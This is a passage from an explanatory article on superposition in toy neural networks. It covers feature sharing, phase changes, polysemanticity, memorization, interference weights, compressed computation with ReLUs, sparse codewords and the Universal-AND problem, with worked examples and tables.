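The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second measures the interference between them. Suppose there are two features and one dimension. Storing one feature and dropping the other gives an error of 1. Storing both, with weights 1 and −1, gives an error of 2. Shrinking the weights to 0.71 and −0.71 reduces the error to 1, the lowest possible when storing both. A linear network therefore gains nothing by overlapping its features.

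When only one feature is active, negative interference is harmless because the ReLU turns it into zero. Shi and colleagues give the example of three arrows in a plane, 120° apart. If one feature is active with value 1, the readouts before the ReLU are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the ReLU recovers all three values exactly. If two features are active with value 1, their readouts are only 0.5 each. If all three are active with equal values, the arrows cancel and h is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features. Sparsity makes these failures rare.

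### Two features in one dimension

In the earlier example, two independent on/off features have to be stored in a single number h. If each feature is on with probability p, a network that stores only the first and always outputs 0 for the second has an expected squared error of p, because its error is 1 whenever the second feature is on.

If h is instead the first feature minus the second, the ReLU readouts fail only when both features are on. Both readouts are then wrong, so the expected squared error is 2p². At p = 0.05, the error is 0.05 for dropping a feature and 0.005 for sharing. Sharing is better for any p below 1/2. Shi and colleagues note that a fairer comparison would let the network that drops the second feature output that feature's average value instead of 0. This lowers its error to p(1 − p), so sharing is better only for p below 1/3.

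A linear readout of the same number does much worse. The best one for the first feature is p + h/2. At p = 0.05 it gives 0.55 when only the first feature is on, −0.45 when only the second is on, and 0.05 otherwise.

| What the layer stores | Readout | Expected squared error at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0 for the second | 0.05 |
| First feature only | average value for the second | 0.0475 |
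| Both, in opposite directions | best linear | 0.0475 |
| Both, in opposite directions | ReLU | 0.005 |

With a linear readout, sharing gives exactly the same error as dropping a feature and outputting its average. This matters for interpretability because researchers often use linear probes to look for features. A linear probe that predicts the first feature from h would explain only half of the feature's variance, while the ReLU readout explains 95%. A researcher could wrongly conclude from the probe's low score that the network had mostly lost the feature.

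### The phase change

Elhage and colleagues studied when sharing begins with two features in one dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first, and how often both features were active from always to 1% of the time. They trained ten networks for each combination and compared the results with the theoretical errors of three solutions: W = [1, 0], which drops the second feature; W = [0, 1], which drops the first; and W = [1, −1], which stores both.

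The comparison is easy to work out if the weights are fixed at these values. Let p now be the probability that a feature is active, and I the importance of the second feature. When both features are active in the shared solution, each readout is too low by the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 1/6, so sharing costs (1 + I)p²/6. Dropping the second feature and outputting its average costs I(p/3 − p²/4). If the second feature is no more important than the first, sharing is therefore better when

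p < 4I / (2 + 5I)

For equally important features the threshold is 57%. For a second feature with a tenth of the first one's importance, it is 16%.

At the threshold, the two solutions have equal errors but very different weights. The second feature's arrow has length 0 on one side of the threshold and length 1 on the other. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with physics, and saw the same sharp boundary in their trained networks. A gradual change in the data can therefore cause an abrupt change in which features the layer contains.

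A network with more features has more arrangements to switch between. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store up to 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, the networks stored two features per dimension, pointing in opposite directions. Features also formed triangles (three in two dimensions), tetrahedra (four in three), pentagons (five in two) and square antiprisms, which are twisted cubes (eight in three). Several of these shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem of how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel each other. The groups tend to be perpendicular, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its own group.

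Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this geometry is specific to the toy model. Even there, making the features unequal distorts it. When they made one of the five features in a pentagon rarer, the other four moved toward it. Once it was rare enough, the network stopped representing it and rearranged the other four into two opposite pairs.

### Does a shared direction mean a shared concept?

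Suppose a vision network uses one number for both "dog head" and "car front" because the two almost never appear in the same picture. Some interpretability researchers have argued that dog heads and car fronts are then the same thing to the network, since nothing in its training forced it to separate them. Others have argued that a network that can reconstruct both features from the shared number must be able to distinguish them.

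The two-feature example supports the opposing view, at least when only one feature is present, because the sign of h then shows which one it is. The first view seems to depend on the shared number rising with both features, as it would with weights 1 and 1. Later layers then couldn't distinguish the features without information from elsewhere. But training a network to copy its input wouldn't favor those weights. At p = 0.05, using them for both storage and readout, with no bias, would give a loss of 0.1, twice the loss from ignoring one feature.

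Weights of the same sign can also keep the features separate. If both features are either 0 or 1, weights of 1 and 2 make h equal to 0, 1, 2 or 3, a different number for each combination. Reading them out takes more than one ReLU. The second feature is ReLU(h − 1) − ReLU(h − 2), and subtracting twice that from h gives the first. A unit that can't be negative can therefore hold two distinguishable features, if later layers can decode them.

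The first view is more convincing as a claim about new data. The network has distinct features but can't freely combine them. Confusing "both" with "neither" adds little error while the features rarely occur together, but the network would be wrong every time on a set of pictures that all showed a dog in front of a car.

How much this matters depends on the features. Some pairs exclude each other by definition; for example, a word can't be both the first and the last in a sentence of several words. Storing such a pair in opposite directions loses nothing, because the error would require both features to occur at once. Dogs and cars only tend to appear separately in the training data, so an input could still contain both and cause the error.

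### Sharing without a shortage

Features can also end up sharing a neuron by chance, even when the layer is not narrow. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Incidental polysemanticity* how training preserves this sharing. Their network resembles that of Elhage and colleagues, but it has at least as many neurons as features and no biases, and it is trained with an additional penalty on the total size of the hidden activations. Each training input contains exactly one active feature.

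Three forces act on a feature's weights during training. The first pushes the length of the feature's weight vector Wᵢ toward 1, changing each weight in proportion to its size. The second, the penalty, pushes every weight toward zero with the same strength λ. The third, interference, is weak at first, so weights larger than about λ / (1 − |Wᵢ|²) grow and smaller ones shrink. This threshold rises as the vector's length approaches 1, and more weights shrink to zero until only the largest is left. With λ = 0.01, for example, the threshold is 0.1 when the squared length is 0.9, and 0.5 when it is 0.98. Each feature therefore tends to end up on the neuron that happened to match it best at the start.

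If two features end up on the same neuron, the outcome depends on the signs of their weights. With the same sign, each feature activates the other's readout, so training shrinks both weights until at least one feature leaves the neuron. With opposite signs, the ReLU removes the interference, so the error is no higher than if the features had separate neurons, and training does not separate them. The initial weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, so about half of the pairs that start on the same neuron should stay there. With n features and m neurons, this gives roughly n²/(4m) shared neurons, or about 2.5 for 100 features and 1,000 neurons. Lecomte and colleagues found that the number in trained networks followed this trend.

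Preventing such collisions by widening the layer takes many neurons. The expected number of collisions falls below one only when m exceeds n²/4, which is 2,500 neurons for 100 features. Lecomte and colleagues suggest duplicating the shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming ones, and continuing training in the hope that each copy will specialize in one feature. This would require fewer neurons, but they had not tested it.

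The result depends on the data, however. A reader of the report objected that the two features on a shared neuron never occur together in this experiment, so sharing has no downside, and predicted that far fewer neurons would stay shared if features sometimes occurred together. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that the effect was worth measuring. Their experiment shows that sharing can occur without a shortage of neurons, but not how common this is in networks trained on realistic data.

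### Steering training toward one feature per neuron

If sharing can depend on the course of training, changing how training starts should be able to reduce it. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tried this in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, using a variant of the copying task. They generated 512 features, of which about eight were active at a time, and compressed them into 64 numbers with a fixed random projection. The network had to output the original 512 features from those 64 numbers, using a hidden layer of ReLU neurons that could be made as wide as the researchers liked. Because the narrow step was outside the network, they could study whether the hidden neurons mixed features when mixing was unnecessary.

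With 1,024 neurons, networks trained at different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) reached the same error with very different neurons. A neuron counted as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its summed responses to all features tested one at a time. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and another five had two. A network's error therefore doesn't indicate how easy its neurons are to interpret.

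The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A neuron that detects one feature in the compressed input also picks up interference from the others, and a negative bias keeps it inactive unless the signal is strong. To steer training toward monosemantic neurons, Jermyn and colleagues started every bias near −1, low enough that no neuron was active. Since an inactive ReLU neuron can't learn, they also let the biases decay slowly toward zero until neurons began to activate. They turned off the decay for the second half of training so that it wouldn't affect the final solution. Networks trained this way were highly monosemantic at every learning rate and had about the same error as before. Penalizing the hidden activations, a more standard method, produced similar results at the best penalty strength.

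The effect of the negative starting bias on error still depended on the network's width. The bias slightly lowered the error in networks with more neurons than features, slightly raised it in those with 256, 384 or 512 neurons, and made no visible difference in those with 128 or fewer. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that mixing features compensates for having too few neurons. Almost no monosemantic neurons remained once feature density reached an average of about 128 active features per input, twice the number of dimensions in the compressed input.

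Even the cleanest networks had a small group of neurons that responded to most features. The group contained 33, 65 and 130 neurons when the compressed input had 32, 64 and 128 dimensions, respectively. None of these neurons has a simple meaning on its own, but together they compute a linear estimate of all the features, which adjusts the confidence of the network's output.

When the network instead had to output the absolute value of each feature, the more monosemantic solutions had lower errors, but a negative starting bias was no longer enough to reach them consistently. The biases also had to decay more slowly, or the learning rate had to be higher. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the new task takes longer to learn, so the biases have decayed too far by the time the neurons specialize.

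### What a network copies when data are scarce

Elhage and colleagues trained their networks on an unlimited supply of fresh examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on fixed sets of examples. The data had 10,000 features, each active on one input in 1,000, and they rescaled every example to length 1. The networks in the main experiments had only two hidden dimensions.

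With few training examples, the vectors for individual features were scattered irregularly, but the hidden activations of the examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network had stored whole examples instead of the features that made them up. Henighan and colleagues call these stored examples data point features.

This works because two examples rarely share an active feature. On average, each has ten active features out of 10,000, so only about one pair in a hundred overlaps. Without overlap, each output belongs to a single example, and a negative bias can silence it for all the others. This gets harder as the number of examples grows, because the corners of the polygon get closer together. With 100 examples, neighboring corners are 3.6° apart, so an example's closest neighbors produce a signal 99.8% as strong as its own. The bias has to remove nearly all of the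 signal, and what remains is large enough only if the corners are about 22 units from the center. With unlimited numerical precision, a network could memorize any number of non-overlapping examples in two dimensions.

With many training examples, the network instead stored five of the 10,000 features in a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. Between these two regimes, neither the features nor the examples formed a clean pattern. The error on new examples was also highest there, so adding data made the network worse before making it better, which is known as double descent.

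Two independent researchers replicated the main results in comments published with the paper. Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes but needed 20,000 examples instead of 5,000 to reach the last one, and neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn found double descent with a tenth as many features and in several other variants of the task. Jermyn also found that, across very different levels of sparsity, networks switched to storing features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the training set. This pattern was less clear in networks with more hidden dimensions.

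All these experiments trained networks on the same target, which was to reproduce the input. An analyst who looked for the known features in a network from the small-data regime would have found nothing readable, although the network had a simple structure in terms of its training examples. Knowing the target function is therefore not enough to predict which features a network will use to compute it.

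### Separating meaningful weights from interference

Knowing the features also doesn't make it clear how they are connected. Combining the two steps of the copying network gives x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), so WᵀW is a table of effective weights from each input feature to each output. For perfect copying, the table should have 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. For two features in opposite directions it is

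| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 1 | −1 |
| To output 2 | −1 | 1 |

The entries of −1 exist only because the features share a dimension. Replacing them with 0 would make the copying perfect, even when both features are on, but a layer with one dimension can't produce that table. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such entries interference weights and tries to separate them from the real weights, which are useful.

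They consider two definitions of interference. One compares each weight with the ideal weight the network would have without superposition, and treats the difference as interference. The other counts an effective weight as real if setting it alone to zero makes the error noticeably larger. The definitions agree in the two-feature example but can differ, for example when the network drops a feature entirely. That feature's diagonal entry is then 0, where the ideal is 1. The first definition counts this gap as interference, but under the second there is no weight to remove.

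Olah and colleagues trained two networks to copy 100 features through a 20-dimensional layer, each from a different random starting point. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Comparing independently trained networks could therefore help identify interference.

When a network copies its input, the real weights are obvious because each output should depend only on its own input. Olah and colleagues made the problem harder by changing the target to ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a sparse matrix of random weights and v is a constant. Each output could now depend on several inputs, some only weakly. In a network with 128 features and 16 dimensions, the small real weights were no larger than many interference weights, so discarding all small weights would have removed some real ones. They could produce this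 overlap only in networks they had not trained to convergence, but they had seen similar overlap in a language model.

Neither definition is practical for a large model, because ten million features would have 100 trillion effective weights between them. Olah and colleagues therefore tested indicators that take less compute, such as a weight's size, its average effect and how often it has an effect. These were better at finding the weights that reduced the error most than at finding every real weight. The researchers present all of this as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it.

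It is also unclear when interference weights can safely be ignored. Olah and colleagues think they probably matter less than real weights for judging whether a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intended, but they aren't fully convinced. Interference weights do affect a network's output. In the two-feature network, an explanation that left out the two entries of −1 would predict (1, 1) when both features are on, but the network outputs (0, 0). Interference weights may also help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail.

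## Computing 100 simple functions with 50 neurons

A network that copies its input through a narrow layer has too little room to store features. A network can also have too few neurons to compute with. Computing ReLU(x) or the absolute value of x separately for each of 100 inputs, like copying, doesn't require combining inputs, but a linear layer can't do it because each output bends at zero. A network with fewer neurons than outputs has to ignore some of the functions or share neurons among them. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, distinguishes superposition for storage from superposition for computation, and notes that researchers had done little to find out whether networks learn the latter in practice.

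### Absolute values with 40 neurons

Elhage and colleagues included an experiment on this in their 2022 paper. One ReLU neuron can't compute an absolute value, but two can:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A trained network with three inputs and six neurons used exactly this formula. The researchers chose absolute values because when a network with a ReLU hidden layer only has to copy its input, it tends to learn positive biases that keep its neurons in the range where the ReLU changes nothing.

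They then trained networks with 100 inputs and 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 absolute values exactly. Each input was 20% less important than the one before. Each neuron responded to a single input when inputs were often active, but when inputs were sparse enough, neurons responded to several and the network represented more features than it had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important inputs tended to stay monosemantic while a few others became highly polysemantic. Many neurons had one large weight and several smaller ones. A researcher who looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most strongly would see only one of its meanings.

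Some neurons were shared unevenly between outputs. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂) and feeds output 1 with weight ½ and output 2 with weight 2. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is −1, the activation is ½, so output 2 correctly receives 1 and output 1 receives an error of only ¼. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the activation is 2, so output 1 correctly receives 1, but output 2 receives 4 instead of 0. Another neuron cancels this large error by strongly inhibiting output 2 whenever x₁ is positive. This pushes the total below zero, and a ReLU on the output turns it into 0.

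One problem with the experiment is that the network applies a ReLU to each of its 100 outputs as well as to its 40 hidden neurons, so the hidden layer doesn't compute all of the nonlinearity. The same 40 neurons are also used both to compute the absolute values and to carry all the information the outputs depend on. If features overlap there, the layer may have too little room to store them or too few neurons to compute with, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The loss doesn't help separate them either. Elhage and colleagues point out that losses at different levels of sparsity aren't comparable, because making the features sparser changes the task.

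### A network that appeared to compute 100 ReLUs

In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a model they called compressed computation to test methods that split a network's weights into meaningful parts. It has 100 inputs, 50 ReLU neurons and no ReLU on the outputs. Each input is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix E gives each input a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, which the neurons read from and write back to. A residual connection adds the embedded input to the neurons' output, and the transpose of E turns the sum back into 100 numbers.

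The target for each output is x + ReLU(x). The residual connection supplies x, so the neurons only have to compute ReLU(x).

The obvious baseline is the naive solution, in which 50 neurons compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and the network ignores the other 50. An ignored feature causes no error when its value is negative and an error of x² when it is positive. Its expected squared error when active is therefore

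½ ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6 ≈ 0.1667

Only half the features have this error, so the average is 0.0833. On sparse inputs, Braun and colleagues' network had a lower loss than this, which suggested that it was computing more than 50 ReLUs with 50 neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. If W_in and W_out are the neurons' weights with the embedding already multiplied in, the network's output is

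EᵀEx + W_out ReLU(W_in x)

Training brings this close to x + ReLU(x). Subtracting EᵀEx from both leaves the part that the neurons have to supply:

W_out ReLU(W_in x) ≈ ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EᵀE

If the embedding directions had length 1 and were exactly perpendicular, EᵀE would be the identity matrix I and M would be zero. But random directions are only nearly perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.03, so the residual connection returns each input with a little of the others mixed in. The neurons can lower the loss by correcting this mixture, so their target is no longer a set of single-input functions.

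Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer directly on ReLU(x) + Mx and reproduced the original results. Random matrices that didn't come from any embedding also gave an advantage over the naive loss. With M = 0, the advantage on sparse inputs vanished. To test whether M had only helped training find a better solution, they trained a network with M and then continued training it without M. Its loss immediately returned to the naive level.

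Judging a network by its responses can be misleading. In the networks trained with mixing, each input produced a similar response at its own output, about 70% of the correct size, through a combination of neurons. Testing the inputs one at a time would therefore have shown what looked like 100 ReLUs.

### Why a little mixing lowers the error

A network with two inputs and one neuron is enough to show the effect. The targets are ReLU(x₁) + mx₂ and ReLU(x₂) + mx₁, where m is a small positive number, and only one input is active at a time. A dedicated neuron computes ReLU(x₁), and its best output weights are 1 and m. A shared neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and both of its output weights are (1 + m)/2.

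| Active input | Target | Squared error, dedicated neuron | Squared error, shared neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | (1, m) | 0 | (1 − m)²/2 |
| x₂ = 1 | (m, 1) | 1 + m² | (1 − m)²/2 |
| x₁ = −1 | (0, −m) | m² | m² |
| x₂ = −1 | (−m, 0) | m² | m² |
| Total | | 1 + 3m² | 1 − 2m + 3m² |

The shared neuron has the lower error for any positive m, and the errors are equal when m is zero. The shared neuron's error falls until m reaches 1/3 and then rises. Bhagat and colleagues saw the same pattern when they scaled up a random M. The loss fell until the typical entry was about 0.03 and rose at larger scales.

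A similar tie holds for 100 inputs and 50 neurons. Suppose a single input is active with value 1. The network's outputs for the 100 possible inputs form a 100 × 100 matrix, which would ideally be the identity. Each column is a weighted sum of the 50 columns of W_out, so the matrix has rank at most 50. By the Eckart–Young theorem, its total squared error is at least 50, which is the naive solution's error. So when M = 0 and only one input is active at a time, no network of this form can have a lower loss than the naive solution.

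With mixing, the matrix to approximate is I + M, which stretches some directions and shrinks others. The 50 neurons can represent the 50 directions it stretches most, and dropping the rest adds less error than it would without mixing. Bhagat and colleagues found that the trained neurons' weights lay mostly in those 50 directions. They also built a network by hand from M alone. Its loss was lower than the naive loss but higher than the trained network's, so their account of the mechanism is incomplete.

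The tie also limits what the critique by Bhagat and colleagues can show. They argue that a network computing in superposition would still have beaten the naive loss with M = 0, but for very sparse inputs it couldn't have done so however it used its neurons. Their experiments are convincing evidence that the reported advantage came from M, but not that 50 neurons can't compute 100 ReLUs in superposition, because training on squared error does little to encourage this.

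### From squared error to fourth powers

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) changed the loss. Heimersheim also co-wrote the original paper and the critique. The new networks have no residual connection, so M is zero and the target is exactly ReLU(x). Each network has 100 inputs, 50 ReLU neurons without biases, and linear outputs. Each input is active 2% of the time, so two are active on average. The researchers trained some networks to minimize the average squared error and others to minimize the average fourth power of the error.

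Networks trained on squared error learned the naive solution, while those trained on the fourth power of the error computed all 100 functions about equally well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how evenly the error was spread using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the 100 features' errors divided by their mean. If half the features have no error and the other half all have the same error, the standard deviation equals the mean and the ratio is 1. The networks trained on squared error had a ratio of 0.999. Those trained with exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 had ratios between 0.028 and 0.046, so spreading the error evenly doesn't require an exponent of exactly 4.

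Any exponent above 2 penalizes one large error more than several small ones whose squares have the same sum. In the two-input example, when m is zero, the dedicated neuron makes one error of size 1 across the four inputs, and the shared neuron makes four errors of size ½. The squares add up to 1 in both cases, but the fourth powers add up to 1 for the dedicated neuron and only ¼ for the shared one.

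In the larger network, an active feature leaks into the outputs of other features through the neurons they share. The network reduces this leakage by making every output too small. On average, an input of 1 produces an output of about 0.81.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same number. Suppose one input is active with value 1, its output is s, and the other 99 outputs receive equally large errors. With 100 features and 50 neurons, the squares of those errors add up to at least s². If they add up to exactly s², the total fourth-power error is

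(1 − s)⁴ + s⁴/99

which is lowest at s = 0.82. With squared error, the total would be (1 − s)² + s², which is lowest at s = ½. At that point it equals ½, the same as the naive solution's average.

With the same target function, number of neurons and data, one loss produced neurons that each respond to a single feature, and the other produced neurons that each respond to about eleven. Having more functions than neurons forces a network to compromise, but doesn't determine whether it drops functions or shares neurons among them.

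Which network is better depends on how error is measured. Judged by fourth powers, the naive solution's error is about 28 times as large as that of the network with shared neurons. But Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained their own versions of both networks and found that the average squared error was 43% higher with shared neurons (0.00119 against 0.00083), close to the 42% given by the rough calculation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's comparison of errors by feature doesn't show this difference because it includes only inputs on which the feature is positive, which leaves out the small false signals at outputs that should be zero. Whether those signals are preferable to missing half the functions depends on the use.

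### Each feature as a set of neurons

The encoder of the network with shared neurons has 5,000 weights, which are either large and positive, around 0.34, or slightly negative, around −0.02. A feature's codeword is the set of neurons to which it has large weights. Each codeword contains five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. Two codewords therefore share about 0.6 neurons on average, so most pairs can share one or none.

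When an input is positive, it activates the neurons in its codeword, and the rest output zero. When it is negative, its large weights push the codeword's neurons below zero, so the ReLU sets them to zero, and its small negative weights activate the other neurons only slightly. All 100 outputs therefore bend at zero, although only 50 neurons can produce a bend. The outputs have no ReLU of their own, which avoids one weakness of the absolute-value experiment. But the neurons still have to carry the 100 results as well as compute them, so this experiment doesn't fully separate storage from computation.

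Active features can interfere with each other when their codewords overlap. If x₁ is 1, x₂ is −1 and the two codewords share a neuron, their contributions to that neuron cancel. That leaves feature 1 with four of its five neurons, so its output falls by roughly a fifth.

Each neuron responds to about eleven unrelated inputs, so no single neuron has a short description, but a codeword can be described in a sentence such as "when these five neurons are active together, this input is positive." To test this idea, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produced in its codeword, moved them to the neurons of another feature's codeword, and ran the rest of the network. They did this for every pair of features with codewords of the same length. The largest output always belonged to the feature whose neurons received the activations, so a feature is identified by which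 neurons are active, not how strongly. This is good evidence that a codeword is an interpretable abstraction, but the test moved one feature at a time, so it doesn't show how well codewords work in combination.

The decoder is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the encoder, the matrix that comes closest to undoing the encoder's linear map. When both are flattened into vectors, their cosine similarity is 0.996. Replacing the trained decoder with the scaled pseudoinverse raised the loss by 15%. Because the codewords overlap so little, each output depends mostly on the neurons in its own codeword. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note the resemblance to random sparse codes that theorists had proposed for computing the AND of many pairs of inputs.

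### Three numbers and a table of codewords

Given the codewords, the researchers could describe most of the network's behavior with three numbers. Let B be a table with a 1 wherever a neuron belongs to a feature's codeword and a 0 everywhere else. Their simplified network is

W_in = aB + b(1 − B)

W_out = c × pseudoinverse of W_in

where a is the weight inside codewords, b is the weight outside them, and c sets the size of the outputs. With the trained network's codewords and the best values of a, b and c, the loss is 1.13 times that of the trained network.

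The three numbers are useless without B, which has 5,000 entries. To test how much the particular entries matter, the researchers replaced the trained codewords with artificial ones of five neurons each. Some were random, and others were regular, meaning every neuron belonged to the same number of codewords. They tested both kinds before and after rearranging them to reduce overlaps.

| Codewords | Encoder weights | Decoder | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
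|---|---|---|---|
| Random | two values | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
| Regular | two values | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.67 |
| Random, overlaps reduced | two values | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.36 |
| Regular, overlaps reduced | two values | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Trained | two values | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Trained | two values | trained | 1.06 |
| Trained | fitted individually | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
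| Trained | fully trained | trained | 1.00 |

An artificial code with small, even overlaps works as well as the trained one. Three properties therefore explain most of the performance: each feature uses about five neurons, every neuron is used equally often, and overlaps are small. These properties don't determine which neurons represent which feature in a given network, so a researcher still has to read that from the weights.

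The remaining gap of 12% or 13% is only partly understood. The large encoder weights aren't all equal, and forcing them to be equal makes the network worse. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about 67% of the variation. But when the researchers fitted individual weights to a regular code, in which every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, the weights varied almost as much as in the trained network. Something other than the number of codewords must therefore affect them.

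The decoder's small differences from a pseudoinverse are also unexplained, but they seem to matter less. Replacing the decoder with a pseudoinverse after training raised the loss to 1.15 times the original, while a network trained with a pseudoinverse decoder from the start reached only 1.05 times. Most of the increase from the replacement therefore seems to arise because the encoder had adapted to the decoder it was trained with.

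The solution doesn't depend on each input having its own coordinate. Restoring the random embedding in 1,000 dimensions, without the residual connection, gave almost identical results. A larger network with 1,000 features, 500 neurons and an embedding in 500 dimensions also spread its error evenly, with a coefficient of variation of 0.06. The researchers didn't look for codewords in that network, so the evidence for the full mechanism comes from the smaller one.

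### Codes that work like a Bloom filter

Gibson (2026), in *Neural networks learn bloom filters*, found similar codes in a network trained on a different task. The network's input is a mixture of a few tokens (words or pieces of words) from a large vocabulary, each with a random positive strength. The output should assign equal probability to every token in the mixture and almost none to the others. The network therefore has to identify which tokens are present but not how strong they are, whereas a network that computes ReLU(x) has to preserve the size of each input.

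The trained network gave each token a sparse codeword. Gibson compares the result to a Bloom filter, a data structure that records a set by switching on a few positions for each item. The filter reports an item as present if all its positions are on, so it never misses an item in the set, but it can wrongly report one that isn't if other items have switched on all its positions.

This becomes more likely as the set grows. Suppose there are 50 positions and each item uses a random five. If the set contains two items that share no positions, ten positions are on, and the chance that another item's five positions are all on is about 1 in 8,400. If the set contains five such items, 25 positions are on and the chance is about 1 in 40.

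In one of the network's rare failures, the codewords of the input tokens completely covered the codeword of another token, and the network gave that token about the same probability as the correct ones. Tokens whose codewords had one uncovered position received less probability.

In this task, a false match is less likely when the codewords of the tokens in the input overlap, because fewer positions are on in total. Codewords still need to differ across the whole vocabulary. When the target is ReLU(x), overlap between active features distorts their values. The same kind of code can therefore benefit or suffer from this overlap, depending on what the output has to preserve.

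Gibson considers the mechanism only partly explained. The hidden layer appears to compress differing input strengths into a narrow range, and the match between codewords explains why false positives are rare. But the analysis doesn't explain why the output probabilities are so nearly equal. Gibson also stresses that there is no evidence that language models use this method.

### Even codes and random codes

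Borobia and colleagues show that one common sign of efficiency appears without any training, which matters here because regular codewords could be mistaken for evidence that training found an especially efficient arrangement. They use leverage, hᵢ, which is the version of capacity based on the best linear readout (Pᵢᵢ in the section on measurement).

Leverage determines how much the other features interfere with a readout. The squares in row i of the projection P add up to hᵢ, and the entry for the feature itself is also hᵢ. Dividing the row by hᵢ makes the readout equal 1 when the feature alone is active with value 1. The squares then add up to 1/hᵢ, of which the feature's own entry contributes 1, leaving

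interference with feature i = 1/hᵢ − 1

A feature with leverage ½ has interference of 1, while one with leverage 0.01 has interference of 99. For F features and N neurons, Borobia and colleagues compare the total with the lowest value possible:

R = (Σᵢ 1/hᵢ − F) / (F²/N − F)

R is 1 when all features have equal leverage and larger when they don't. In the networks trained on fourth powers, leverage ranged only from 0.48 to 0.52. In those trained on squared error, it ranged from 0.009 to 0.994, roughly as expected from the naive solution.

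The researchers also calculated how many features can be active before a linear readout with a cutoff becomes unable to detect at least one of them reliably. Every feature remains detectable as long as the number of active features is below this limit. The results for 50 neurons and 100 features were:

| Encoder | R | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on squared error | 18.6 | 1.0 |
| Trained on fourth powers | 1.0006 | 4.5 |
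| Random, untrained | 1.02 | 3.2 |

R clearly distinguishes the two trained networks but barely distinguishes the network trained on fourth powers from random weights. A value near 1 therefore isn't evidence that training found a good code. Like the other scores based on weights, R also doesn't detect when features share a direction with the same sign. For example, if 100 features share 50 perpendicular directions this way, two to each, R is exactly 1.

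Training does raise the detection limit, with all features remaining detectable when up to four are active instead of three. The benefit comes from the encoder. When Borobia and colleagues kept a random encoder fixed and trained only the decoder, the limit was 2.9. The relative advantage over random codes shrank as networks got wider, from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400. All the networks were trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones may have needed more.

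These limits describe the worst feature in the worst case, not typical performance. The tests also used features that were either 0 or 1, although the networks had been trained on values between −1 and 1. On 99% of test inputs, the networks trained on squared error gave nearly the same outputs as a plain linear readout. A neuron dedicated to one feature is linear as long as that feature is never negative, so this agreement doesn't show that the ReLU had no effect on the training data.

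The same calculation applies to the dictionaries that researchers use to interpret language models. Borobia and colleagues examined 24 published sparse autoencoders and 16 weight matrices from a language model, and all 40 had less even leverage than random codes of the same size, with R between 1.006 and 1.20. Other researchers had trained matching versions of ten of the autoencoders on a randomly initialized copy of the same language model, and R was closer to 1 for all ten of those versions, at 1.004 to 1.007. The unevenness therefore seems to come from what the language model had learned rather than from fitting an autoencoder, although this comparison covers only one model.

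## Computing the AND of every pair of inputs

Unlike copying and elementwise ReLU, AND requires a network to combine its inputs. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how many neurons a network needs to compute the AND of every pair of its inputs at once. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, so the target requires many combinations and strongly favors sharing neurons.

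### The Universal-AND problem

The network receives m inputs, each 0 or 1, and at most s of them are 1 at once. It has one layer of d ReLU neurons and a separate linear readout of that layer for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Each readout must be within ε of the correct AND for every allowed combination of inputs. If ε is less than ½, applying a cutoff at ½ to each readout gives the exact answer.

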